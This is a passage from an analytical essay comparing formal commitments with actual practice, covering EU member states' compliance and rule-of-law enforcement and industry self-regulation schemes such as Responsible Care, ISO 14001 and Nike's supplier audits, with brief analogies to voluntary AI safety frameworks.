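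The administrative explanation has better support than the one based on a belief that good members comply, because researchers had described the specialised offices before anyone needed them to explain the puzzle. It also helps explain why new members tended to settle infringement cases faster than old ones. The explanation based on belief is plausible, but it is inferred from a pattern in 25 countries.

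If the administrative explanation is right, it mattered that the EU made candidates build the administrative systems and use them for years before admitting them. By contrast, a company gets much of the credit for a voluntary AI accord when it signs.

### Dead letters

Infringement records come from the Commission's files in Brussels. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2007) draws instead on research in the new member states. In 2005 and 2006, Falkner, Treib and their colleagues studied whether workers in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia were getting what the law promised them. They interviewed officials and held group discussions with people the laws directly affected, or with their representatives. Falkner and Treib later turned the project into a book, *Compliance in the Enlarged European Union* (2008), with Elisabeth Holzleithner and others.

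*Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (Falkner, 2010) reports how four new members handled three directives. The Working Time Directive limits weekly hours and guarantees rest periods and annual leave. The other two ban discrimination at work, one on grounds of sex and the other on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In ten of the 12 cases, counting each directive in each country as one case, the country wrote the directive into national law largely on time and essentially correctly. In an earlier project on six similar labour laws in the 15 old members, fewer than a third of the cases met roughly the same standard.

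Governments made their own choices about how to adopt the rules. Slovenia had to cut the legal maximum working week from 50 hours to 48 and add two days of annual leave, and its government worked out a compromise with unions and employers. Slovakia's centre-right government used all the flexibility the directive allowed, over the objections of weak unions. The Hungarian and Slovenian anti-discrimination acts went well beyond what the EU required. Both failures were in the Czech Republic. In early 2006, almost two years after accession, the lower house of the Czech parliament passed a comprehensive anti-discrimination bill, but the Senate rejected it and the governing coalition lacked the absolute majority needed to override the Senate. This also counts against the idea that new members would take revenge once they had joined, since the Czech government was still trying to comply when the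 EU could no longer keep the country out.

Workplace practice was very different. Many employees worked longer than the law allowed because they needed the money, and hospitals ran shifts far over the limit. Some employers avoided hiring young women because they might become pregnant. Gay employees often hid their sexual orientation for fear of discrimination. Falkner and Treib traced most of these problems to the people and institutions that should have enforced the law.

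- **Employees rarely sued.** Many didn't know their rights, because nobody had run an effective information campaign, and others feared for their jobs. The directives forbid employers to retaliate, but this did little to reassure people.
- **Courts were slow.** A first ruling in a labour case took about a year in Slovenia, 14 months in Slovakia, one to two years in Hungary and up to three years in the Czech Republic. Czech courts also paid little attention to one another's rulings, so similar cases often ended differently.
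- **Inspectors looked elsewhere.** The labour inspectorates had enough staff overall, but they concentrated on accidents and undeclared work. Many inspectors had technical training and knew little about working time or discrimination. In Slovakia and Slovenia, employee representatives complained that inspectors were too close to employers and spared firms in financial trouble.
- **Unions were weak.** They organised 17% of employees in Hungary, 22% in the Czech Republic, 31% in Slovakia and 44% in Slovenia, compared with around 80% in Denmark and Sweden. In most situations they couldn't bring a case unless an individual worker came forward.
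- **Equality bodies were new.** Three of the countries had set up public offices to help victims of discrimination, but these lacked money, standing and visibility. The Czech Republic hadn't created one.

Falkner and Treib called this pattern the "world of dead letters". Political parties fight over the text of a law and often pass a good one, but the state then lacks the means to enforce it. Falkner and Treib found the same pattern in two old members, Ireland and Italy. They also found that the obstacles to EU law held back the countries' own laws, which suggests that enforcement was weak in general and that governments weren't singling out EU rules for neglect. This seems to fit what Chayes and Chayes describe as a problem of capacity, although some of it looks more like indifference, since Slovakia was cutting the number of inspectors at the time.

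Three directives on one subject can't show how a country treats EU law as a whole. Börzel and Sedelmeier objected that rules on equality at work are hard to enforce in old and new members alike. They cited Toshkov, who had examined electronic communications, consumer protection and animal welfare in the eastern members and found no evidence that problems applying EU law were larger or different in kind there.

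Zhelyazkova and two co-authors (2017) tried to reconcile the good transposition figures with the poor results in case studies. For 24 directives on the single market, the environment, social policy, and justice and home affairs, they measured separately whether a country transposed the directive late, whether its law matched the directive, and whether its practice did. According to Börzel and Sedelmeier's summary, gaps between law and practice were no more common in the new members than in the old, except in social policy, the field Falkner and Treib had studied.

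Zhelyazkova's team relied on evaluation reports, a type of source whose quality other scholars have questioned, and the four fields it studied are a small part of EU law. Still, this is the most direct comparison of practice in old and new members, and it suggests that some rules did remain dead letters, but mostly in certain fields. A plausible reason is that some people harmed by a breach are more likely to complain than others. A company that can't sell its goods in another member state has lawyers and a reason to complain, whereas a nurse working an illegal shift may want the overtime pay.

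Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2018), in *When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations*, found that the people who apply EU rules often do more than is required by the national laws that implement them. They did so partly because the laws were incomplete or ambiguous, and how far they went depended on the policy's support in society. In such cases, an outsider who reads only the national law would underestimate compliance.

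### What the Commission can and can't see

New members can have good infringement records even when some of the laws they adopted are not applied in practice, because the Commission detects some breaches much more easily than others. Governments must notify it of the national laws that put a directive into effect, so it can tell from its own records when a law is missing. To find out that a Slovak hospital runs illegal shifts, however, it depends largely on complaints from citizens, businesses, unions and other groups.

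Researchers disagree about how much this distorts the records. Börzel and Sedelmeier pointed out that infringement cases do include incorrect application of EU law, and that there was no evidence of systematic bias towards certain countries. Falkner wrote that cases typically arise because a government hasn't notified the Commission of a law, and hardly ever because it has failed to apply one. She added that the Commission doesn't know about many, perhaps most, violations in social policy.

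An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Country A fails to enact 10 directives and enacts another 100 without applying them. Country B fails to enact 40 and leaves 60 unapplied. If the Commission finds 90% of the missing laws and 10% of the unapplied ones, it will open 19 cases against A and 42 against B, although A has more failures in total. If A's unions are also weak, so that the Commission hears about only 5% of its unapplied laws, A's total falls to 14, a third of B's. The institutions that failed to enforce the directives at home were, in part, the ones that might have reported the failure to Brussels, so a country where they are weak applies fewer of its laws but has a better record than its practice justifies.

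But this could explain away the whole eastern record only if eastern members applied the rules worse in most fields, or if complaints were much rarer there. The comparison of 24 directives is evidence against the first possibility outside social policy. Nobody has measured complaint rates well enough to rule out the second.

The new members' lead in transposition appears to be real. In early 2006 they had yet to transpose an average of 1.2% of single-market directives, compared with 1.9% for the old members. The Czech Republic had reported national laws for about 90% of directives in August 2004 and for more than 99% two years later. These figures cover only what governments reported, so they don't show whether the laws were complete or correct. In practice, the new members probably applied the rules about as well as the old ones in most of the fields researchers have compared, and worse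 in worker protection. That is still much better than the incentives model predicted.

Counts of published AI safety frameworks have the same blind spot.

### Reversed, institutionalised or left empty

The political scientist Antoaneta Dimitrova distinguished three things that can happen to an imported rule after accession. Politicians may reverse it, by repealing the law or removing the parts that matter. The rule may become institutionalised, meaning that people routinely follow it as written. Or it may remain an empty shell, an unrepealed law that hardly anybody uses.

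In this approach, which McDonagh applied to Slovakia, accession starts a new round of bargaining at home. Before entry, a party that disliked a rule often gave way because the whole country stood to lose membership. After entry, the politicians who can change the rule, along with unions, employers and campaign groups, can act on their own preferences again. If people with influence want the rule, they will push to put it into practice. If the politicians in charge want to repeal it and would lose little by doing so, they probably will. The rule is likely to become an empty shell when repeal would do serious political damage but nobody with influence at home cares enough to enforce it. The working-time laws came close to this in the four countries that Falkner and Treib studied. Repeal would have openly broken EU law, and the workers who stood to benefit were badly organised.

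Infringement records can't be used to distinguish rules that are followed in practice from rules that exist only on paper, because the required law has been passed in both cases. They are better for detecting when a government has reversed a rule, but only if EU law requires that rule. The EU had also asked candidates to adopt rules outside its ordinary law, such as protections for minorities. After accession, the Commission had no infringement procedure to defend those rules, so governments faced much weaker consequences for undoing them. In this respect, those rules are more like a voluntary AI accord than single-market law is.

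Before joining the EU, Slovakia and Poland passed laws that set up independent authorities to oversee the civil service. In an early reversal, both countries abolished these authorities in 2006, Slovakia in June and Poland in October. This made it easier for politicians to control officials. Over the same period, Slovakia had one of the best records in the EU on infringements of EU law.

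## When are reforms undone after the reward has been paid?

Slovakia and Poland broke no EU directive when they abolished their civil service authorities in 2006, because the EU had asked candidates for more than its own law required of members. In 1993 EU leaders decided that a new member must have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. Candidates therefore set up anti-corruption agencies, gave judges more independence and let minorities use their own languages in public offices. The EU had little detailed legislation in these areas, so it had little to enforce after accession.

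A government that repeals an ordinary single-market rule has to defend itself in court, but one that took control of judicial appointments could argue, at least at first, that the EU treaties left the organisation of courts to each country and that older members chose their judges in various ways.

Politicians also had more to gain from undoing these reforms. An independent prosecutor may send a minister to prison, while a food-labelling rule mostly costs manufacturers money. The reforms often constrained the same people who could repeal them, and they mostly benefited ordinary citizens, who were hard to organise.

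Slovakia weakened one such reform without repealing it. In 1999, while it was trying to catch up with other candidates for EU membership, it let citizens use a minority language with officials wherever the minority made up at least 20% of the local population. In 2009, five years after Slovakia joined the EU, a different government left that law in place but added fines of up to €5,000 to a separate law that protects the Slovak language. Slovakia softened its language rules in 2011, after a party with many ethnic Hungarian voters entered government.

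### Bulgaria and Romania: inspection with hardly any penalties

The EU tried to keep some influence over Bulgaria and Romania after they joined in January 2007. It could have postponed their accession by a year under a special clause, but admitted them on time and kept inspecting them through a new Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM).

Romania's four benchmarks were to reform the judiciary, establish an agency to check the integrity of officials, tackle high-level corruption and fight corruption in local government. Bulgaria had six, including one on organised crime. The Commission listed specific demands under each benchmark and revised them over the years. It reported on each country twice a year from 2008 to 2012 and usually once a year after that.

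The penalties were weak. The Commission could take "appropriate measures" under the accession treaty, but only in the first three years. The only concrete measure it mentioned was letting other members refuse to recognise Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, and it never seriously threatened to do so. Bulgaria lost €520 million of EU money in 2008, but *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?* (Sedelmeier and Lacatus, 2019) points out that the Commission was acting on suspected fraud with EU funds, as it could have done in any member state. Some analysts mistook the loss for a sanction under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM).

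The Commission can punish breaches of ordinary EU law but often doesn't know about them. Under the CVM, its own staff monitored Bulgaria and Romania, but it could do little about what they found. For *Post-Accession Conditionality*, Gateva (2010) interviewed more than 80 people, mostly EU officials, and almost all agreed that progress had been slower and harder than expected. Gateva blamed "toothless" threats and the fact that the EU could no longer offer further steps towards membership as a reward. Yet Bulgaria was doing very well on ordinary EU law, and in 2008 it became the first member state with no overdue directives.

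Sedelmeier and Lacatus covered the years up to 2015 and found a better record, at least in Romania. For every anti-corruption demand in the CVM reports, they scored the Commission's verdict from 0 (no progress) to 3 (very good progress or full implementation), which produced 600 scores. Romania scored higher than Bulgaria throughout, and its scores were high by 2015. Bulgaria improved less, and its scores in 2014 and 2015 were below some of its earlier ones.

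Most of Romania's improvement can't be due to the formal penalties, which expired at the start of 2010. Some governments threatened to keep both Romania and Bulgaria out of Schengen, the area without internal border checks, until they met the CVM's demands, so that threat doesn't explain why Romania improved more. Sedelmeier and Lacatus credit the institutions that Romania had built with the CVM's support, above all its National Anticorruption Directorate, where young, well-trained officials used their powers energetically. In their account, the CVM mainly made it embarrassing for politicians to obstruct these institutions openly, and gave protesters something to rally around.

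This evidence is preliminary because the scores depend on the Commission's judgement and count trivial and important demands equally, and the two countries' lists of demands barely overlapped. Sedelmeier and Lacatus also found no clear evidence that corruption itself had fallen. That could be means-ends decoupling, or the new institutions may have needed more time.

Romanian politicians tried to undo the reforms. On 31 January 2017 the government issued a late-night decree that would have decriminalised abuse of office where the damage was below 200,000 lei (about €45,000). Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the government withdrew it within a week. But the following year the justice minister got the directorate's chief prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, dismissed. The president opposed the dismissal, but the Constitutional Court ruled that he couldn't refuse it.

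The Commission formally closed the CVM in September 2023. By then the EU had a stronger instrument in its post-pandemic recovery fund. Bakó's *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality* reports that the CVM's benchmarks reappeared as conditions for payments from the fund to both countries.

### Hungary and Poland: one lawful step at a time

Neither Hungary nor Poland was under a CVM. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of parliamentary seats in 2010, enough to replace the constitution legally. Among many other changes, the government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many of the most senior ones almost at once. It could present each measure as an ordinary reform and, for most, name another democracy that did something similar. Whatever the effect, an AI company is also within its rights when it rewrites its safety framework.

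Poland's Law and Justice party never had the votes to change the constitution, so it used ordinary laws. The most consequential one changed who picks the members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Judges used to choose most of the members, but after changes in 2017 and 2018 politicians chose them. Every judge the council has nominated since then has a contested title, and there are now about 3,000 of them, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026).

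The EU's main political sanction was Article 7 of its treaty, which lets governments suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. All the other members must first agree that the breach exists. The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017 and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018, so each country could rely on the other's veto. The governments never voted on sanctions against Poland, and the Commission withdrew the case in May 2024, after the Law and Justice party lost power.

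Court fines were quicker. In July 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend a new chamber that disciplined judges. Poland didn't, so that October the court fined it €1 million a day. Poland refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. In 2022 Poland replaced the chamber with another, and in April 2023 the court halved the daily fine because Poland had partly complied. The fines totaled roughly €550 million. Poland gave up the chamber but kept the more important politically chosen council.

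### Withholding the money

By then the EU could also hold back funds, which for Hungary and Poland were worth far more than the fines. The rule-of-law conditionality regulation, which took effect in January 2021, lets the EU suspend payments to a member only if its breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. A government can mistreat its judges without triggering the regulation if EU money is safe. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that it must also consider whether another instrument would protect the budget better. The EU used three sets of rules against Hungary.

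| Rules | Who decides | What Hungary had to fix | Money at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 conditionality regulation | National governments, on a Commission proposal | Corruption risks to EU funds | €6.3 billion from December 2022 | Governments released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
| General rules for EU regional and social funds | The Commission | Breaches of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including on judicial independence | Nearly €22 billion, overlapping with the row above | The Commission released €10.2 billion in December 2023 |
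| Post-pandemic recovery fund | Mainly the Commission | 27 conditions, known as super-milestones | About €10.4 billion | Before its 2026 change of government, Hungary received only about €0.9 billion, an advance that did not depend on the super-milestones |

The prospect of EU money led Orbán's government to reform the courts. Hungary passed a package of judicial reforms in 2023, and on 13 December it published a further law that the European Commission had been waiting for. The government notified the Commission by letter in the early afternoon, and the Commission confirmed the release of the money shortly after 17:30, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023).

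At an EU summit that opened the next day, Orbán dropped his veto on membership talks with Ukraine. Parliament suspected a trade, as Daniel Freund (2026), a German member of the European Parliament, recounts in *EU Advocate General*. It sued the Commission in March 2024. In February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the court to annul the release. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she concluded that the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and "effectively being applied". She also found that the Commission had failed to address later legislation that could cancel out the reforms, and hadn't explained its decision. She rejected the claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament hadn't substantiated that claim well enough. Her opinion does not bind the court,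 which had not ruled by August 2026, going by the case list of the legal journal eucrim.

If the court agrees with her, EU law will distinguish between adopting a reform and implementing it. A country would then have to show that judges actually work under the new rules, which takes longer than adopting the rules.

Withholding money achieved much less on corruption. The 2022 measures suspended 55% of the commitments in three regional development programmes. They also barred new EU grants to the public interest trusts that ran many Hungarian universities and had politicians close to the government on their boards. In December 2024 Hungary amended the law on the trusts and asked for the ban to end, but the Commission refused, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. EU commitments expire if a country can't use them in time,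 so at the end of that month Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of the suspended money, but the government still didn't give way.

The incentives model offers a plausible reason. Orbán's government could pass a judicial reform and still have plenty of influence over the courts, but honest public procurement would have cut off the contracts that sustained its allies. If a government thinks it would lose power by complying, a few billion euros for the national budget won't be enough to persuade it.

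### Where matters stand in late 2026

Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026 after promising voters he would get the EU money released. On 29 May he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on the release of €16.4 billion, which IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026) puts at about 13% of Hungary's annual budget. In return Hungary promised to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, and to strengthen its own anti-corruption authority. It had until 31 August to meet the conditions on the recovery money. By October the government had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), and the other member states lifted the 2022 measures. On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met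 all but one of the conditions for the remaining €10 billion of its recovery money, as Euronews reported in *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

Brussels had been offering most of this money since 2022, so the main change in 2026 was the government. The frozen funds may have helped the opposition win by giving it a popular promise, but voters had many other reasons to turn against a prime minister after 16 years, and one election isn't enough to separate these causes. It is also too early to say that the reforms work. Hungary wrote them in a few months to meet a deadline and has so far produced mostly legislation.

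In February 2024, two months after Donald Tusk's government replaced Law and Justice, the European Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because of the new government's plan to restore judicial independence. Bakó objects that Poland got funds before any meaningful judicial reform, and cites the EU's own auditors, who found that the Commission applied its conditions inconsistently and documented them poorly.

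Nearly three years later, Poland has not carried out the central part of the plan. In February 2026, President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, vetoed a bill that would have let judges choose the members of the judicial council again. On 30 November he vetoed another bill, meant to settle the status of the 3,000 judges and their rulings. He said it would divide judges "into better and worse". The council is now considering a complaint to the Constitutional Tribunal, but experts interviewed for Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko marszałek Czarzasty. KRS szykuje swoje skargi do TK* (2026) said the courts can't be repaired without the president's signature.

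Tusk's government seems willing but unable to carry out the plan, so withholding the money might not have produced the reform either. It would have given the president's side a reason to compromise, but also punished a government that was trying to comply. The Commission can fairly be blamed for treating a plan as good evidence of results when the plan depended on a president who opposed it.

### What slowed the reversals

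Penalties that continued after accession had some effect, as with the Polish disciplinary chamber and the Hungarian judicial reforms of 2023. In both cases the government gave up something it could do without. A penalty failed to change Hungary's asylum rules. In June 2024 the EU's court fined Hungary €200 million for ignoring an earlier judgment, plus €1 million for each further day it did not comply. The same daily rate had won a partial concession from Poland, but Orbán had built much of his politics on keeping migrants out, and more than a year later Hungary was still refusing to comply.

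Domestic groups stopped the Romanian decree in 2017, and having a minority's party in government helped soften Slovakia's language rules. In Poland, large protests in July 2017 persuaded President Andrzej Duda to veto two of the government's court bills, including the one on the judicial council. He then proposed his own versions, which still let politicians choose most of the council, and signed them that December. The Polish protesters had to keep a crowd interested in the details of judicial appointments for five months, whereas the Romanians simply wanted one decree withdrawn and could see at once whether they had won.

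The success of court action depended on law and speed. The EU's court ruled against Hungary's early retirement of judges in November 2012. It relied on the EU ban on age discrimination at work, because it had not yet found a rule on judicial independence that it could apply to national courts. By then the government had filled many of the senior posts, and most of the judges who had held them didn't get them back. In February 2018, in a case about the pay of Portuguese judges, the court held that the EU treaty itself requires members to keep their courts independent. When Poland forced out a large part of its Supreme Court that July by lowering the retirement age, the EU's court ordered Poland in October to reinstate the judges while the case continued. Poland changed the law before the end of the year, and the judges went back to work.

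Courts had much less success with the Polish judicial council. Poland's Supreme Court found in 2019 that the council was not impartial or independent, and the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2021. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the council no longer matched its role in the constitution. The council kept nominating judges despite these rulings. Each new appointment left a later government with one more judge whose career and judgments in ordinary divorce and debt cases it would have to sort out.

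## What happens when buyers, investors and lenders demand a standard?

A customer can punish a supplier much faster than the EU's court could punish Poland, by ordering from someone else. But customers, investors and lenders can only punish violations they find out about, and most never visit the plant. They rely on a certificate, a membership or a ratio in an annual report. Researchers have compared several of these signals with what the organisations did.

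### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites American polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms hurt careful ones. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join. Some socially responsible investment funds began to reward firms that adopted such standards.

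The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no targets for emissions. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could achieve by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

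King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They could do this because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they are members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Then they measured how each firm's emissions changed from year to year relative to that norm. In their main models, members improved more slowly than non-members.

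The difference stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This test is weak because it depends mostly on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, so members could truthfully report large cuts.

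The firms that joined were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. If they were firms that found it hard to cut pollution, comparing them with non-members could make the programme look worse than it was. This is the opposite of the bias Downs and colleagues had warned about, where a treaty looks effective because it attracts states that would have complied anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to correct for this by using influences on membership that had nothing to do with the plant in question. For example, political pressure in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join without directly changing what a Dow plant in Louisiana emitted. They found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and in several versions of the analysis members' toxicity-weighted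 air pollution was 7–9% higher. In the published version of the paper, which covered more plants, they estimated that members' toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher. The size of the effect depends a lot on the method, but none of these estimates shows an average benefit.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Plants in the programme had more of these accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 elsewhere. After adjusting for the kind of company that joined, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%. That estimate is only weakly significant, and when they matched similar plants instead, it fell to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Membership had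 no significant effect on fatal accidents. It probably did prevent some accidents, though perhaps far fewer than the 69% estimate implies.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attributed the contrast to each goal's costs and benefits for a company. An accident destroys the company's own property and raises its insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Workers also have a strong reason to help. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned production process, and several of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company gained little by cutting them.

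To fix this, the programme made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, but the results still count against the idea that any outside auditor is good enough. Who pays the auditor is a separate problem.

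The programme may have done more for the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry had set up the programme. King and Lenox had pointed out that a trade association can protect its members by trying to change public perception rather than by reducing pollution. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing. That could be true even if the programme had prevented no injuries, because members may differ from the average manufacturer in size, equipment and type of work.

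### A certificate that careless firms can also get

Many industrial buyers ask suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental impact. To be certified, a facility needs policies, procedures and regular reviews, but it doesn't have to keep its pollution below any particular level. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether certified facilities pollute less.

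One reason may be that facilities with the same certificate behave very differently. Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, surveyed the American certificate holders. Facilities that had built the standard into their daily operations were more likely to report environmental improvement, as were those that set clear performance goals and tracked them. These are the facilities' own reports, and a manager who says the system is part of daily work may also be inclined to say it succeeds.

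Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities had, on average, no better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well did better. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers as having put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems. A buyer who saw only the certificate couldn't tell which facilities had implemented the standard well.

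This is the main reason that market demands are so often met only on paper. The supplier gets the order by showing the certificate, and the buyer won't notice if it spends money on anything more. King and Lenox add that a shared standard can work as a "smoke screen". Without a shared standard, each firm would respond to outside pressure in its own way, and the differences would help outsiders spot the bad firms.

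Competition on price makes the problem worse. Suppose two certified factories bid to sew the same shirt (the numbers here are invented). Each spends $5.00 on cloth and labour and 5 cents on passing the audit, but only one spends the further 40 cents needed to pay overtime properly. If the buyer takes the lowest certified bid, the factory that underpays can bid $5.40 and make a profit of 35 cents, while the other would lose money at that price. The buyer's demand has then added 5 cents of audit costs to each shirt, and the order still goes to the factory that breaks the rule.

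Buyers can get firms to follow a standard in practice if they keep monitoring them after certification. Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply according to what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, argues that outside pressure affects how far a firm puts the standard into practice, but that the relationship may not be linear, so more pressure may not always lead to fuller implementation.

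### Factories that sew for Nike

In the 1990s campaigners attacked Nike over conditions in its suppliers' factories, and it responded with a code of conduct and a large auditing programme. Richard Locke, a political scientist, and his colleagues obtained Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. They concluded in 2007 that monitoring alone had achieved little. Conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse.

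Audit scores could also mislead. Locke and his colleagues compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar scores, but one was a much better place to work. Its workers earned more, had a say in how they organised their work and seldom faced forced overtime.

Conditions improved more where Nike combined its audits with help in scheduling work and raising quality. A later study by Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke covered about 300 factories, some of which had adopted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that relies on trained workers to find and fix defects. Adopting lean manufacturing reduced serious breaches of the rules on pay and hours by about 15 percentage points. A factory that depends on skilled workers has a business reason to treat them well enough that they stay. Lean manufacturing had no clear effect on health and safety, where that reason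 was presumably weaker.

Buyers also cause some of the breaches they forbid. If a brand changes a design late and won't move the delivery date, the factory may have to choose between illegal overtime and losing the customer.

### Banks that met the standard on paper

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a similar demand after the 1997 East Asian financial crisis, asking Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand for stricter financial supervision in return for rescue loans. Most governments in the region promised to adopt international best practice. *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Walter, 2004) examined whether they had.

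Much of Walter's evidence concerns the Basel capital ratio, which compares a bank's own capital with its loans and other assets, weighted by risk. The international minimum was 8%, and 90% of the countries in a World Bank survey said they had adopted it. He compared the official ratios with the rating agency Moody's assessment of the same countries' banks.

| Banks in | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's average rating of financial strength, March 2003 (A is strongest, E weakest) |
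|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |

Indonesia's banks had a much better official capital ratio than American banks, but Moody's gave them its worst possible rating. Moody's considers more than capital, so its ratings don't measure compliance directly. The accounts of DBS Thai Danu Bank are clearer evidence. Singapore's regulator made the bank's Singaporean parent disclose what the Thai accounts would look like under Singapore's rules. The bank was solvent under Thai rules, but under Singapore's it had about five times as many bad loans and was technically insolvent.

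Thai banks could get such results legally. From April 2000 the rules let them count some bad loans as healthy as soon as they renegotiated them, and many of those loans went bad again. Japan let banks count past losses as capital because the losses might reduce their future tax bills. These tax credits made up more than half of core capital at the major banks, although they had value only if the bank returned to profit.

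Walter later called this pattern "mock compliance" in *Governing finance*, a book on Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, also concluded that people in the region generally feigned compliance with international financial rules.

Walter doesn't attribute all of this to bad faith. He thinks leniency was often justifiable, because strict rules would have forced governments to close or rescue many banks in the middle of a slump. The IMF had demanded the standards and assessed whether countries met them, but it also had a reason not to expose shortfalls, because announcing that Thai or Indonesian banks were short of capital might start a bank run.

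Walter expected the widest gaps where compliance is expensive and hard for outsiders to check. The IMF's standard for publishing economic data is cheap to meet, and the IMF publishes whether each country meets it. By the end of 2003, eight of the nine East Asian economies that could meet it had done so. None of the ten economies in his sample had fully adopted international accounting standards, which are costly for firms and hard for outsiders to check. These results fit his prediction, but they don't show whether cost or ease of checking mattered more, because the data standard is both cheaper to meet and easier to check.

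Singapore and Hong Kong set their minimum ratio at 12%. Walter's explanation is that the crisis had done less damage to their banks, which were able to comply and wanted to show that they could. National wealth doesn't explain the difference, because Japan was rich and its banks still relied on lenient rules.

### Where practice improved

American nuclear power companies also regulate themselves through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a company, and in one case the commission ordered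 a shutdown.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later said that effective programmes draw on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, evaluate members clearly and impartially, and give members a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care's later experience suggests that evaluation achieves little unless members who do badly face consequences.

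The nuclear companies faced someone who could see how they operated and punish them. The Nike suppliers that improved, and the chemical companies that had fewer accidents, mostly did things that also served their own interests. Singapore's banks could easily afford to follow the rule. No buyer improved practice in any of these cases by asking to see a certificate, though there are only a handful of cases and they differ in many other ways.

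### Practice without a policy

Some organisations carry out a practice without committing to it in a written policy. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, argues that this makes sense when outsiders can easily see what an organisation does, because a written policy would raise their expectations and make the practice harder to change or drop later.

Desai tested the idea on community policing in a national panel of American police agencies. Agencies that used community policing methods more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but this link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures and needed more flexibility. Desai also expected powerful outsiders to push agencies into writing a policy as the practice spread, but found no support for that. The study covers one practice in one profession, so it can't show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

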